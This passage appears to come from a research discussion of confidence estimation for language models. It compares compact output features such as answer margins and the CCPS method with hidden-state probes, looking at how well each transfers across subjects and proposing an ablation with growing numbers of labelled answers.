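Compact features might also transfer better to new subjects. A margin of 3 means the same thing for the output distribution in history as in chemistry, while a hidden-state direction that separates right from wrong answers in history may depend on the topics of the training questions. The evidence for better transfer is mixed so far. CCPS worked well on MMLU after training on other datasets, but it was often poorly calibrated in the later tests by Miao and colleagues, and hidden-state probes ranked answers better on questions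 about images.

A compact summary such as the margin can also discard something useful, because it doesn't show what the question is about. If a model is often wrong about tax law, a probe might detect the subject from the hidden state and lower its score.

The CCPS ablation lacks a comparison with a well-tuned probe. Running that comparison with increasing numbers of labelled answers could also show how much of the benefit comes from easier learning. If the features only make learning easier, their advantage should shrink as the number of labels grows.
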